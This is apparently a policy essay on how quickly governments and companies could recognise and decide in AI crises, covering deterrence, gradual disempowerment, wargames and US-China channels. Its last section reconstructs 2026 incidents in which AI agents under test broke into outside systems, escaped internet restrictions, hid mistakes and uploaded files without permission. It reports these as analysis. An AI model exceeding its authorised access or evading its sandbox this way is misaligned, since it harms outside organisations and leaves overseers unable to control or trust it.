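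There may be no threshold to identify. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy. The outcome depends on the gap between the two countries' capabilities, and if Chinese systems always remained nearly as good, China would probably not lose its position. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also argues that sabotage probably could not reliably stop a rival's progress.

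Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems to have tested where that line is. The example fits sabotage of a power grid better than AI research. A state that takes down a grid knows what it has done, but a company that automates its research one task at a time may never reach a point that its own managers would call recursion.

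If the critics are right, leaders would have no known last turn, which should weaken the deadline effect. Waiting would still carry risk. If leaders put the chance that the window will close at 2 per cent each month, no single month looks urgent, but the risk over a year is about 21 per cent. One worrying intelligence report could raise the monthly estimate to 20 per cent and make waiting look reckless.

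*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to live through the arrival of advanced AI, whatever course it takes, by making its AI systems more resilient, developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces and keeping its long-term options open. This would relieve much of the time pressure on a government that could survive being behind for a while. Missile submarines serve a similar purpose in a nuclear crisis. The strategy would help little if the leader's advantage were as complete as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear.

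### Less time to think, or a last chance to act

Payne's games suggested that knowing which turn is last can change a player's choice even when the player has as long to think as before, so it matters whether AI would create a known deadline or leave less time to think.

| Source of pressure | Deliberation time | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Automated weapons and hacking | Shorter, because machines act between meetings | Only before a move that nobody can undo |
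| AI warning and advice | Shorter, partly by the government's own choice | None by itself |
| A rival's expected lead in AI | Possibly weeks or months | The moment when leaders expect sabotage to stop working |

A missile warning gives leaders very little time to think and a fixed deadline. An AI crisis would resemble one most closely if several of these pressures came together. A government that thinks it will soon lose its chance to act might use automated hacking tools against a rival's data centres. The rival might not know whether missiles would follow, and its AI advisers might recommend a response within the hour. The attacker would have had months to prepare, but the victim would have no more time than leaders have in a missile alarm.

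### GENIE and the case that machines save time

Computers can also give leaders more time. In the missile warning example, officers spent three minutes assessing the signal. If software compared the sensor readings in one minute, the president would gain two minutes. In a longer crisis, leaders could gain hours, because staff spend much of their time collecting reports and working out options.

*GENIE* (Wilkenfeld, Kraus and colleagues, 1995) reports an early test of this idea, in which one player in a simulated crisis had a computer program to help with negotiation. In the scenario, Sikh hijackers had forced an airliner bound for India to land in Pakistan, and demanded the release of up to 800 prisoners. Three players represented India, Pakistan and the hijackers. They could reach an agreement, or one of them could end the talks by storming the plane or blowing it up. Each player's points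 depended on the outcome and when it happened, and delay generally favoured the hijackers.

GENIE calculated and graphed these points. By its designers' count, comparing four outcomes over 20 periods for all three parties took 2,400 calculations. The program also highlighted outcomes that suited several players and calculated what a player could be sure of getting by leaving the talks, so the player could tell when an offer was too low.

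The players were 57 students in 19 groups of three. The Pakistani player had GENIE in ten groups, and nobody had it in the other nine. Everyone received two hours of training and a cash payment that depended on points. Before the game, students with and without GENIE did about equally well on a quiz about calculating the points.

| | Pakistani player had GENIE | Nobody had GENIE |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached agreement | 7 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
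| Pakistan's average score (out of 1,000) | 599 | 471 |
| Hijackers' average score | 567 | 473 |
| India's average score | 443 | 454 |
| Average total for the group (out of 3,000) | 1,610 | 1,397 |

Most of these differences favour GENIE, but none is statistically significant. Wilkenfeld and colleagues put the probability that such a difference in agreements would arise by chance at 12 per cent. An exact calculation, which suits such small groups better, gives about 25 per cent. India did no better when Pakistan had GENIE.

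GENIE had a clearer effect on the motives players reported. Those with the program ranked upholding a principle much lower than those without it did. Wilkenfeld and colleagues concluded that the unaided players could do the calculations in a quiet room but not under the pressure of negotiation, and so fell back irrationally on principle. The explanation is plausible, but relying on principle may not be irrational. A government that refuses to trade prisoners for hostages may be thinking about the next hijacking, which the scoring did not count.

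The experiment varied who had the program but not how much time players had, so it cannot show that GENIE made up for a short deadline. It also cannot show what happens when both sides have such a tool, a situation that could lead to a race to decide faster. The players also knew the value of every outcome, whereas a real government has to guess. *The negotiation training model* (1998), a follow-up article, still described its results as preliminary.

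Rautenbach wants researchers to run wargames many times with and without AI advisers. Adding different time limits would test whether the advisers save time. If teams with an adviser and one hour did as well as unaided teams with three, the adviser would in effect have saved two hours. Researchers would also need to run games in which both sides have advisers. Even then, leaders would benefit only if their governments spent the saved time on thinking, whereas in the officers' account of Lavender it went into approving more targets.

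### What governments have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, cites this agreement in its discussion of inadvertent war.

The agreement covers the last step in a nuclear decision. It does not stop either country from using AI to detect an attack, rank the options or recommend a response. It also sets no minimum time for deliberation, so a leader who approved a machine's recommendation after 20 seconds would still formally be in control.

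Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which promotes shared norms for military AI. The same article suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the American and Soviet navies used to manage dangerous encounters. Governments would share information about the automated systems they deploy, so that an accident would be less likely to be mistaken for an attack. This information would help in a fast crisis only if it reached the officers on duty, which Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch did not.

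## AI dangers that build slowly or go unrecognised

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI knows roughly what it fears and when it wants to act by. With other AI dangers, officials might never have a deadline. Harm could build up over years through steps that each have an ordinary explanation, and nobody would call the emergency meeting where a crisis decision begins.

### Creeping crises

Researchers who study disasters call this pattern a creeping crisis. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, April 2020) defines it as a threat to widely shared values or to systems that people need to live. The threat develops over time and across places, and smaller events precede it. Public attention to it comes and goes, and the authorities do too little about it. The paper gives Covid-19 as an example.

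The usual definition of a crisis requires people to agree that a threat needs an urgent response. In a creeping crisis, they may not have noticed the threat, or they may have noticed it and still not acted. A creeping crisis develops over a long time and has no clear beginning or end. The phase that looks worst may be followed by a worse one, and the problem can continue after the public has lost interest.

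Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard's *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* includes a case study of bacterial resistance to antibiotics. Most prescriptions make sense for the patient who receives them, but each adds a little to the resistance, and there is no single day when the drugs stop working. In *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* (2021), Magnus Ekengren told the Swedish Defence University that the researchers had introduced the concept of a creeping crisis because existing concepts had not helped anyone to act early.

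The concept covers two problems that need different remedies. Better monitoring helps when nobody has noticed a threat, but it changes little when everybody has heard of the threat and they disagree about who should pay. The case studies can't show how often slow threats fade without doing much harm, because researchers choose threats they already consider serious.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe slowly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government little by little until they can no longer recover it, even if no AI system rebels and no single advance is transformative.

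One argument is that firms and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. A ruler who treats them badly risks strikes, lost revenue and desertion. If AI systems do most of the work and their owners pay most of the taxes, people may keep their votes but lose much of the bargaining power behind them.

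Each step towards replacing people with AI makes sense to whoever takes it. A firm that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that replaces them, and a ministry that keeps its human caseworkers has longer queues. The shift also reinforces itself, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying against rules that would slow it.

As an invented example, suppose the share of important decisions that people make themselves falls by 8 per cent a year. After 20 years it would be at 19 per cent of its original level. If officials treated only a fall of one fifth within a single year as an emergency, they would never see one. If they measured the fall from the original level instead, it would reach one fifth in the third year. Governments could not set such a threshold today, because there is no agreed way to measure human influence.

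"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, makes the strongest case that an AI crisis would have no clear start. It describes small changes whose benefits people notice at once, and the officials who would have to raise the alarm may themselves rely on the AI systems. The paper supports this with reasoning about incentives rather than data, which is hard to avoid for something that has not happened. It is more convincing about how a government could miss the danger than about whether the danger will come.

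### The Soviet bomb and the ten months after it

On the situational cube, a slow danger that nobody takes seriously falls in the inertia corner, where threat is low, time is plentiful and the event is a surprise. Hermann thought that no office would consider such an event its responsibility, and that it would compete for attention with matters that seemed more serious. One of his examples is De Gaulle's sudden withdrawal of the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO in 1959, which annoyed Washington but did not seem to need a response by any set date. An odd result in an AI company's safety tests could easily be neglected in the same way, with several agencies reading the report and none responsible for acting on it.

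If officials do recognise a grave danger and saw it coming, the situation is deliberative, and agencies bargain over what to do. Hermann's most detailed example begins with the first Soviet atomic test.

| Date | Event | Days since the test |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb | 0 |
| 3 September | An American aircraft picks up radioactive dust from the test | 5 |
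| 23 September | Truman tells the public | 25 |
| 1 October | Mao Zedong proclaims the People's Republic of China | 33 |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman orders a review of American strategy | 155 |
| 7 April | Truman receives the review, NSC-68 | 221 |
| 25 June | North Korea invades the South | 300 |
| 30 September | Truman approves NSC-68 as policy | 397 |

American officials had expected a Soviet bomb in 1952 or 1953, but the first test came in 1949. Even an event as conspicuous as a nuclear explosion went unrecognised for at least five days, and scientists needed about two more weeks to conclude that the radioactive dust they had collected came from a bomb. The test did not force a decision, because the Soviet Union would need years to build a large arsenal and Washington would face the same choice a month later.

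Paul Nitze of the State Department led the review, which called for a large military build-up. Truman was trying to hold defence spending to around 13 billion dollars a year, and his defence secretary, Louis Johnson, had staked his reputation on cuts. NSC-68 included no cost estimates, so Truman sent it back for them. Officials argued through the spring, and in Hermann's account the attack on South Korea ended the argument. Within about a month of the invasion, Truman asked Congress for some ten billion dollars more. Military spending more than tripled over the next few years.

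North Korea invaded with infantry and Soviet-made tanks. The attack did not involve the bomb and was not the danger that officials had been debating, but it made NSC-68's general claim about Soviet intentions much easier to believe. The months of argument had been useful because they left a strategy paper ready when money became available. That advantage had little to do with whether the paper was right, and any other plan for dealing with the Soviet Union would have had the same chance if someone had prepared it.

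One case cannot show that only a shock settles such debates, and Hermann describes another that was settled without one. American officials began work on a peace treaty with Japan in 1947, disagreed for years, and signed it in September 1951. Hermann thought the critical step was putting one man, John Foster Dulles, in charge of the treaty at the State Department. However, the treaty was a low-threat matter, and much less money was at stake than in NSC-68.

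None of the 300 days between the test and the invasion was a crisis in Hermann's sense. He also defined a crisis in the international system as a whole as an abrupt change in one of its basic features, and slow dangers don't meet that definition either. He pointed out that a gradual shift in exchange rates could eventually transform relations between countries without ever being a crisis. AI dangers that people have forecast for years fall outside his definition for the same reason, however bad they are.

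Officials had also anticipated the Soviet bomb without agreeing on what to do about it, so forecasting it left them with positions to defend. Something similar seems likely with AI, since many officials now expect serious harm but agree on little else. In Hermann's experiments, players who faced a high threat but had both time and warning showed no sign of deciding differently from usual.

Having a lot of time to decide can mislead people, because that time can run out without anyone noticing. In the argument about disempowerment, the first decision is whether to keep people in charge. At some point it becomes the much harder decision of whether to take control back from systems that the country can't run without, and no ultimatum or radar warning would mark the change.

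### How exercises about AI set the clock

The point at which a game begins largely determines whether players can fail to recognise a danger. RAND developed its "Day After" method in the 1990s for exercises on nuclear proliferation and cyberattack. Players first deal with a future emergency, then return to the present and discuss which preparations would have helped. RAND has since used the method for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. In one of these games, players act as the president's senior security advisers while cyberattacks damage American infrastructure and kill people. They learn from the opening briefing that they face an emergency, and meetings in the game run in roughly real time.

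The players knew that something was wrong, but not who or what was responsible. According to RAND, their preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed a hostile state or an AI system out of human control. This fits Hermann's simulation experiment, in which players were more likely to act when they blamed a hostile state.

Intelligence Rising, which Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox helped to develop, covers a much longer period. Teams lead AI companies and governments from roughly the present until AI transforms the world. A session takes several hours, with each turn covering about a year or two, and the game doesn't open with an emergency. Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years reported that races between teams were destabilising, and that an unexpected crisis could dramatically change the course of AI development. They were describing recurring patterns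 rather than a measured effect, and the people running a game strongly influence which crises occur.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a half-day tabletop exercise whose moves cover weeks or months. Participants play governments, company leaders and the AI systems themselves. The uncertainty arises because whoever plays the AI systems knows the systems' goals, while the others have to infer them from what the systems do and say. Participants report that some leaders press on despite worrying signs because a rival is close behind. That is plausible, but anecdotes from different groups and organisers can't show how often it happens.

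Players in the old RAND games expected a crisis and couldn't overlook it. People who attend an exercise about dangerous AI are also looking for dangerous AI, so exercises probably make the delay in recognising a danger look shorter than it would be in a government with other things to do. An exercise in which each turn covers a year also can't include a week-long crisis unless the organisers stop the calendar.

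A better test would hide the start of the crisis from the teams. Each team would receive weekly reports on a fictional AI programme, which would be dangerous in half of the games and merely disorganised in the rest. A team could declare an emergency at any time but would be penalised for a false alarm. Organisers could then measure how many reports each team needed to recognise the danger.

A team would probably need many worrying reports to recognise a danger that builds slowly. Suppose it initially puts the chance that an AI programme is dangerous at 2 per cent, and each worrying report is one and a half times as likely if the programme is dangerous as if it is safe. One report raises the chance to 3 per cent, which hardly justifies an emergency meeting. Ten independent reports raise it to 54 per cent. A team that judges each report separately, or whose members change every few months,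 would miss this combined effect.

### Tools that need a declared event

The most prominent new tool for AI crises, a "bilateral communication channel" between the US and China, depends on somebody noticing a crisis. The two governments announced it at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to the statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), Beijing wanted it for "AI incidents" and the White House for "SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology. Days earlier, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) had reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

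A hotline between the US and China would be useful if, for example, AI agents from one country got into the other's power grid. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. In the same article, the fund manager Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

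Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US-China AI Dialogue Begins"), describes the channel as one for major sudden incidents. This is the newspaper's wording and may not match any agreed text. If it does, slow dangers fall outside the channel. Even under a broader definition, officials would not call Beijing to report a slight decline over the past year in how much people matter.

By early December 2026 the alert channel was still mostly a promise. The US and China held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing the channel as a future plan (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The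 Straits Times reported no major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. Neither government seems to have announced a result from it or said that anyone is staffing the channel.

A related military memorandum on preventing accidents has also been delayed. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the delay to differing views within the American administration. Even when a line works, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

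Even a well-staffed channel needs information to pass on. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI Security Channel Must Include"), note that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, though some states have passed such laws. The voluntary White House accord of September commits companies to fix safety problems but sets no deadline for reporting them. The federal agency that tests AI models has $15 million a year, while its British equivalent has almost $90 million. In China the state has more power over companies, but several bodies share oversight.

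Regular talks and routine notices do not depend on anyone first recognising an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. The two militaries already have one to some extent, and their working groups on crisis communication and on encounters at sea both met in November. The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1987, when they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which have passed on routine notices such as those of missile launches.

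The same idea can apply to companies. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet Caixin, suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. In December the companies that had signed the White House accord accepted deadlines for some of their duties, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* ("The White House Sets Deadlines for AI Companies That Signed the Accord"). These duties apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. By 31 December the companies are to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

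The same meeting reaffirmed the American government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography are not, for now, an immediate and general threat to security. That may well be correct, but a judgement that holds only for now needs to be reviewed on a fixed date, and the announcement doesn't seem to set one.

Scheduled reviews can also fail in a way that Hermann's cube describes. Regular low-threat business becomes routine, and officials treat this year's item as they treated last year's. An auditor who finds the same small problems every January may stop reporting them as problems. A review is more likely to catch a slow change if it compares results with a fixed starting year and if the auditors can reopen questions that earlier reviews settled.

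### Fast endings and visible accidents

The main objection is that slow build-ups often end quickly. In 1914, nearly four weeks of relative calm came before the ultimatum to Serbia. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. If that is right, an AI crisis would have a clear start, but it would come late.

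A simple model shows how gradual change can produce a sudden end. Suppose the failure of one system brings down r others on average, and each of those does the same. As long as r is below 1,

expected number of failures = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose companies and ministries come to depend on each other's AI systems, so that each failed system directly brings down r others on average, and r rises by 0.05 a year from 0.5. Counting the first failure, an accident takes down 1/(1 − r) systems on average. That is two systems at the start, four after five years and twenty after nine. In the tenth year r reaches 1 and the formula no longer gives a finite total. The yearly rise in r is the same throughout, but the early accidents are small enough to reassure people.

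The model assumes that nobody reacts, but people probably would. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. Workers who lose their jobs can strike or vote for someone who promises to stop the machines, and enough unrest could halt progress or at least force governments to treat the matter as urgent. The slow scenario would then become a political crisis with an obvious beginning, perhaps well before people had lost the means to respond.

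A visible accident could serve the same purpose. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects this to happen with military AI. He told VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that fatal mistakes will happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The error would have to be large enough to shock people but still leave them meaningful decisions to make.

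The best precedent for a useful shock is from 1947. American officials had watched Western Europe's economy and politics deteriorate through the last months of 1946 without adopting a major new policy. On 21 February Britain told Washington that it would stop aid to Greece from 1 April. Within about fifteen weeks, the Truman administration had arrived at the Marshall Plan. In Hermann's terms, this was an innovative situation, in which a serious threat comes as a surprise but leaves time to think.

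The British note gave a date nearly six weeks away, came from the government that was causing the problem, and described a gap that money could fill. After an AI accident, by contrast, officials may first have to work out whether the cause was an attack, an engineer's mistake or the system itself. If they conclude, perhaps correctly, that it was an engineer's mistake, they will fix the mistake and the longer trend will continue.

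## How fast the 2026 AI agent incidents unfolded and were noticed

In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the computers of real organisations. Nearly all of these agents were models that companies were testing or training. Company reports, testimony and government papers record when some of the incidents began, when they ended and when somebody noticed them, which is enough to calculate their recognition lags.

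The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test and looked for material that would help them pass. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. In the other well-documented case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It took internal files and credentials and wrote files of its own, but reached no patient records, according to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). A third intrusion, into a New South Wales (NSW) parks service web application that held data on fires, came to light in October.

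On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September, Google confirmed an incident from May. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to reach (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

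| Incident | Start | End | Developer noticed | Those affected noticed | Government told | Public told | First major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 13 July | 20 July | 13–15 July | By 16 July (law enforcement) | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | OpenAI halts the tests, 20 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 18 June | 11 August | 11 September | 10 September | 24 September | Agency takes the portal offline, 15 September |
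| OpenAI, NSW parks service | June | – | 29 September | 1 October | 1 October | 2 October | – |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April | – | By 30 July | – | – | 30 July | Pause in riskier training, reported 31 August |
| Google | May | – | By September | – | – | September | – |
| OpenAI, outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | – | – | By 25 September | Wide pause, by 25 September |

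A dash marks a date that is not firmly established.

### Where the dates disagree

The Medicare dates differ by a day between sources because of time zones. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, drawing on papers that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November, puts the breach at about four to five in the morning of 19 June, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco. The papers show that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, while Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* gives 11 August. Either way, the lag between the breach and OpenAI's record of it is 54 days.

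It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) put the detection "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July at the earliest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The last action that Hugging Face recovered was on the afternoon of 13 July, so that would put detection on Saturday 11 July, the day the intrusion began. The table follows Hugging Face's own wording.

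Sources also give two figures for the length of the attack. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, in which the recovered actions run for about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half of those days. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected the duration it had first published.

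OpenAI's account of how it noticed the attack has had less outside scrutiny than its account of the attack itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the signs that OpenAI staff saw in May and June, and the discovery on 20 July.

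### Short intrusions and long lags

In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. On 11 July they took 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions, or more than five a minute, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most of these actions were tiny, so the rate is weak evidence of how fast two governments' automated systems would exchange moves that mattered.

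Noticing took much longer than acting in both of the cases that can be measured well.

| Incident | Length of the harmful activity | Developer's recognition lag | Lag of those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | About 2.5 days | 9 days | 2 to 4 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | About an hour | 54 days | 84 days |
| OpenAI, NSW parks service | – | 91 to 120 days | 93 to 122 days |
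| Anthropic, three organisations | – | At most 120 days | – |
| Google | – | At most 152 days | – |
| OpenAI, outside chatbot | – | At most 5 days | – |

OpenAI took more than three times as long to learn of the Hugging Face attack as the agents took to carry it out. The Medicare portal intrusion took about 1,300 times as long to notice as to carry out, based on a rough estimate that it lasted an hour. The parks service figures are ranges because no exact date in June is available. The upper limits for Anthropic and Google assume that the incident began on the first day of the month and that the company noticed it on the day it told the public, so the real lags were probably shorter.

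The Medicare portal stayed open for 88 days after the breach. For the first 54 of them, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. After finding out, it took 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Its email went to an address for tip-offs from the public and went unread for almost 36 hours, until a daily check of the inbox. The agency, Services Australia, spent the next four days confirming the weakness before it took the portal down. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened the first 54 days but not the next 29, which depended on when the company decided to disclose the breach.

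Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company waited 29 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Students of decision-making usually recommend a careful search for information, but here the extra weeks delayed the warning without making it accurate. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. The statement of 29 September then listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Kwon now says it is better to inform people even with partial information.

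He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The time the agency took to recognize the breach therefore reflects how long OpenAI took to disclose it.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had alerted New South Wales to the parks service intrusion within 48 hours because it now monitored models in real time during training, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The 48 hours run from 29 September, when OpenAI became aware of the intrusion, which had happened in June, according to Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026). Two days was a great improvement on 29 days, but the case is no evidence that OpenAI now notices intrusions as they happen.

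### Who had a decision to make

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia knew the agent was in the Medicare portal while it was there, so nobody had a decision to make before the incident ended by breakfast time. The first real decision came on 15 September, when the question was whether to take the portal offline because someone else might exploit a weakness in it.

After that, the only deadline Australian officials seem to have felt was the date the public might find out. On the morning of 18 September, a member of the minister's staff pointed out that OpenAI had promised to publish some incidents within six business days and others within twelve, and asked whether the Medicare breach would be among them. The agency's security chief said he would seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual consent. The prime minister's office learned of the breach the next day. The possible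 announcement cannot explain all of the hurry, though, because the minister had already asked for an urgent meeting on 17 September.

Hugging Face's staff had to make decisions during the attack or just after it, as they closed the weakness, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials. They used AI models to analyse the attackers' log, and reported doing in hours what would usually take days. The first models they tried, through other companies' services, refused to process the material because it looked like an attack, so they switched to a model they could run themselves. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, possibly because the intrusion had spread over a weekend.

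For five to seven days, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its own data were affected. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.) On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about credentials its staff had found while investigating a separate alert, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. The two companies realised only then that they were investigating the same incident.

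A gap like this would matter far more between hostile states, since Hermann's players were more likely to act when they blamed an enemy. A government that found an AI agent in its networks during a confrontation might wrongly suspect its adversary for a week.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to act, and none of them looked like an emergency.

- Around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using the internet when it should not have been able to.
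- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the hacking tests. The staff on call investigated, linked the activity to the tests, and advised that there was no need to stop them.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made an internal system fail, staff found that the agents had taken control of it. They took the system offline the same day and spent two days on repairs.
- On 7 July the tests resumed. The agents reached the public internet again on 8 July and entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

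On 27 June the staff had two weeks before these tests seriously harmed anyone outside the company, and they could have paused a test run with little loss. But they did not believe that anything important was at stake, so in Hermann's terms the perceived threat was low and the situation was not a crisis. More time would not have helped, because they already had enough and used it to decide that nothing much was wrong. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

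When OpenAI noticed on 19 July, its agents were still breaking into the company's own systems, which set off the alert. Staff removed the agents' access in the first hours of 20 July. This is the only point in the six incidents when a developer clearly had to make a decision under time pressure, and engineers made it.

### The pauses

OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July and blocked them from running. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models responsible. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July staff shut down one more version in that family, which they had found still running.

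Wider pauses took longer. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. According to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

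After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run, and by 25 September it had paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools. That was a much faster reaction to a smaller event. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), instead tied the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites, which would mean it came weeks or months after its cause. Both accounts may be true, since the larger summer incidents could have started a debate about pausing that the smaller September one settled.

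OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). No government had ordered any of these pauses or set a date for them, so the companies chose when to act. Apart from the containment of 20 July, they acted after the harm had ended.

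### What the record leaves out

These incidents were mostly failures in tests and training, not moves by one state against another. The agents were trying to finish assigned tasks, and OpenAI and Hugging Face shared information freely once they realised what had happened. A government that had deliberately used agents to break into a rival's network would have no reason to tell the victim, so the victim could take longer to find out. But the harm in the Medicare case was so slight that there was little to notice. If the agent had shut down the payments system, Australians would have known the same day. Long lags should be expected with quiet intrusions, but not with attacks meant to cause harm.

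The lags also depend on one another. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI found the Australian cases because its agents' attack on Hugging Face led it to search its records. Without that attack, the 54-day lag might have been 200 days, or the company might never have looked. Its search now goes back to November 2025.

Many known cases have no public timeline. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, so the table covers only a small share of them. On 16 September, the company published six other cases of models behaving in unintended ways, such as hiding mistakes or uploading files to the internet without permission. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, it had discovered some of them on 25 May, 114 days before it published them.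 The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one incident to October 2025.

OpenAI said that this list was not comprehensive. It had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, Reuters found that OpenAI officials had known of agents taking over a disused German wiki in the spring and had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident.

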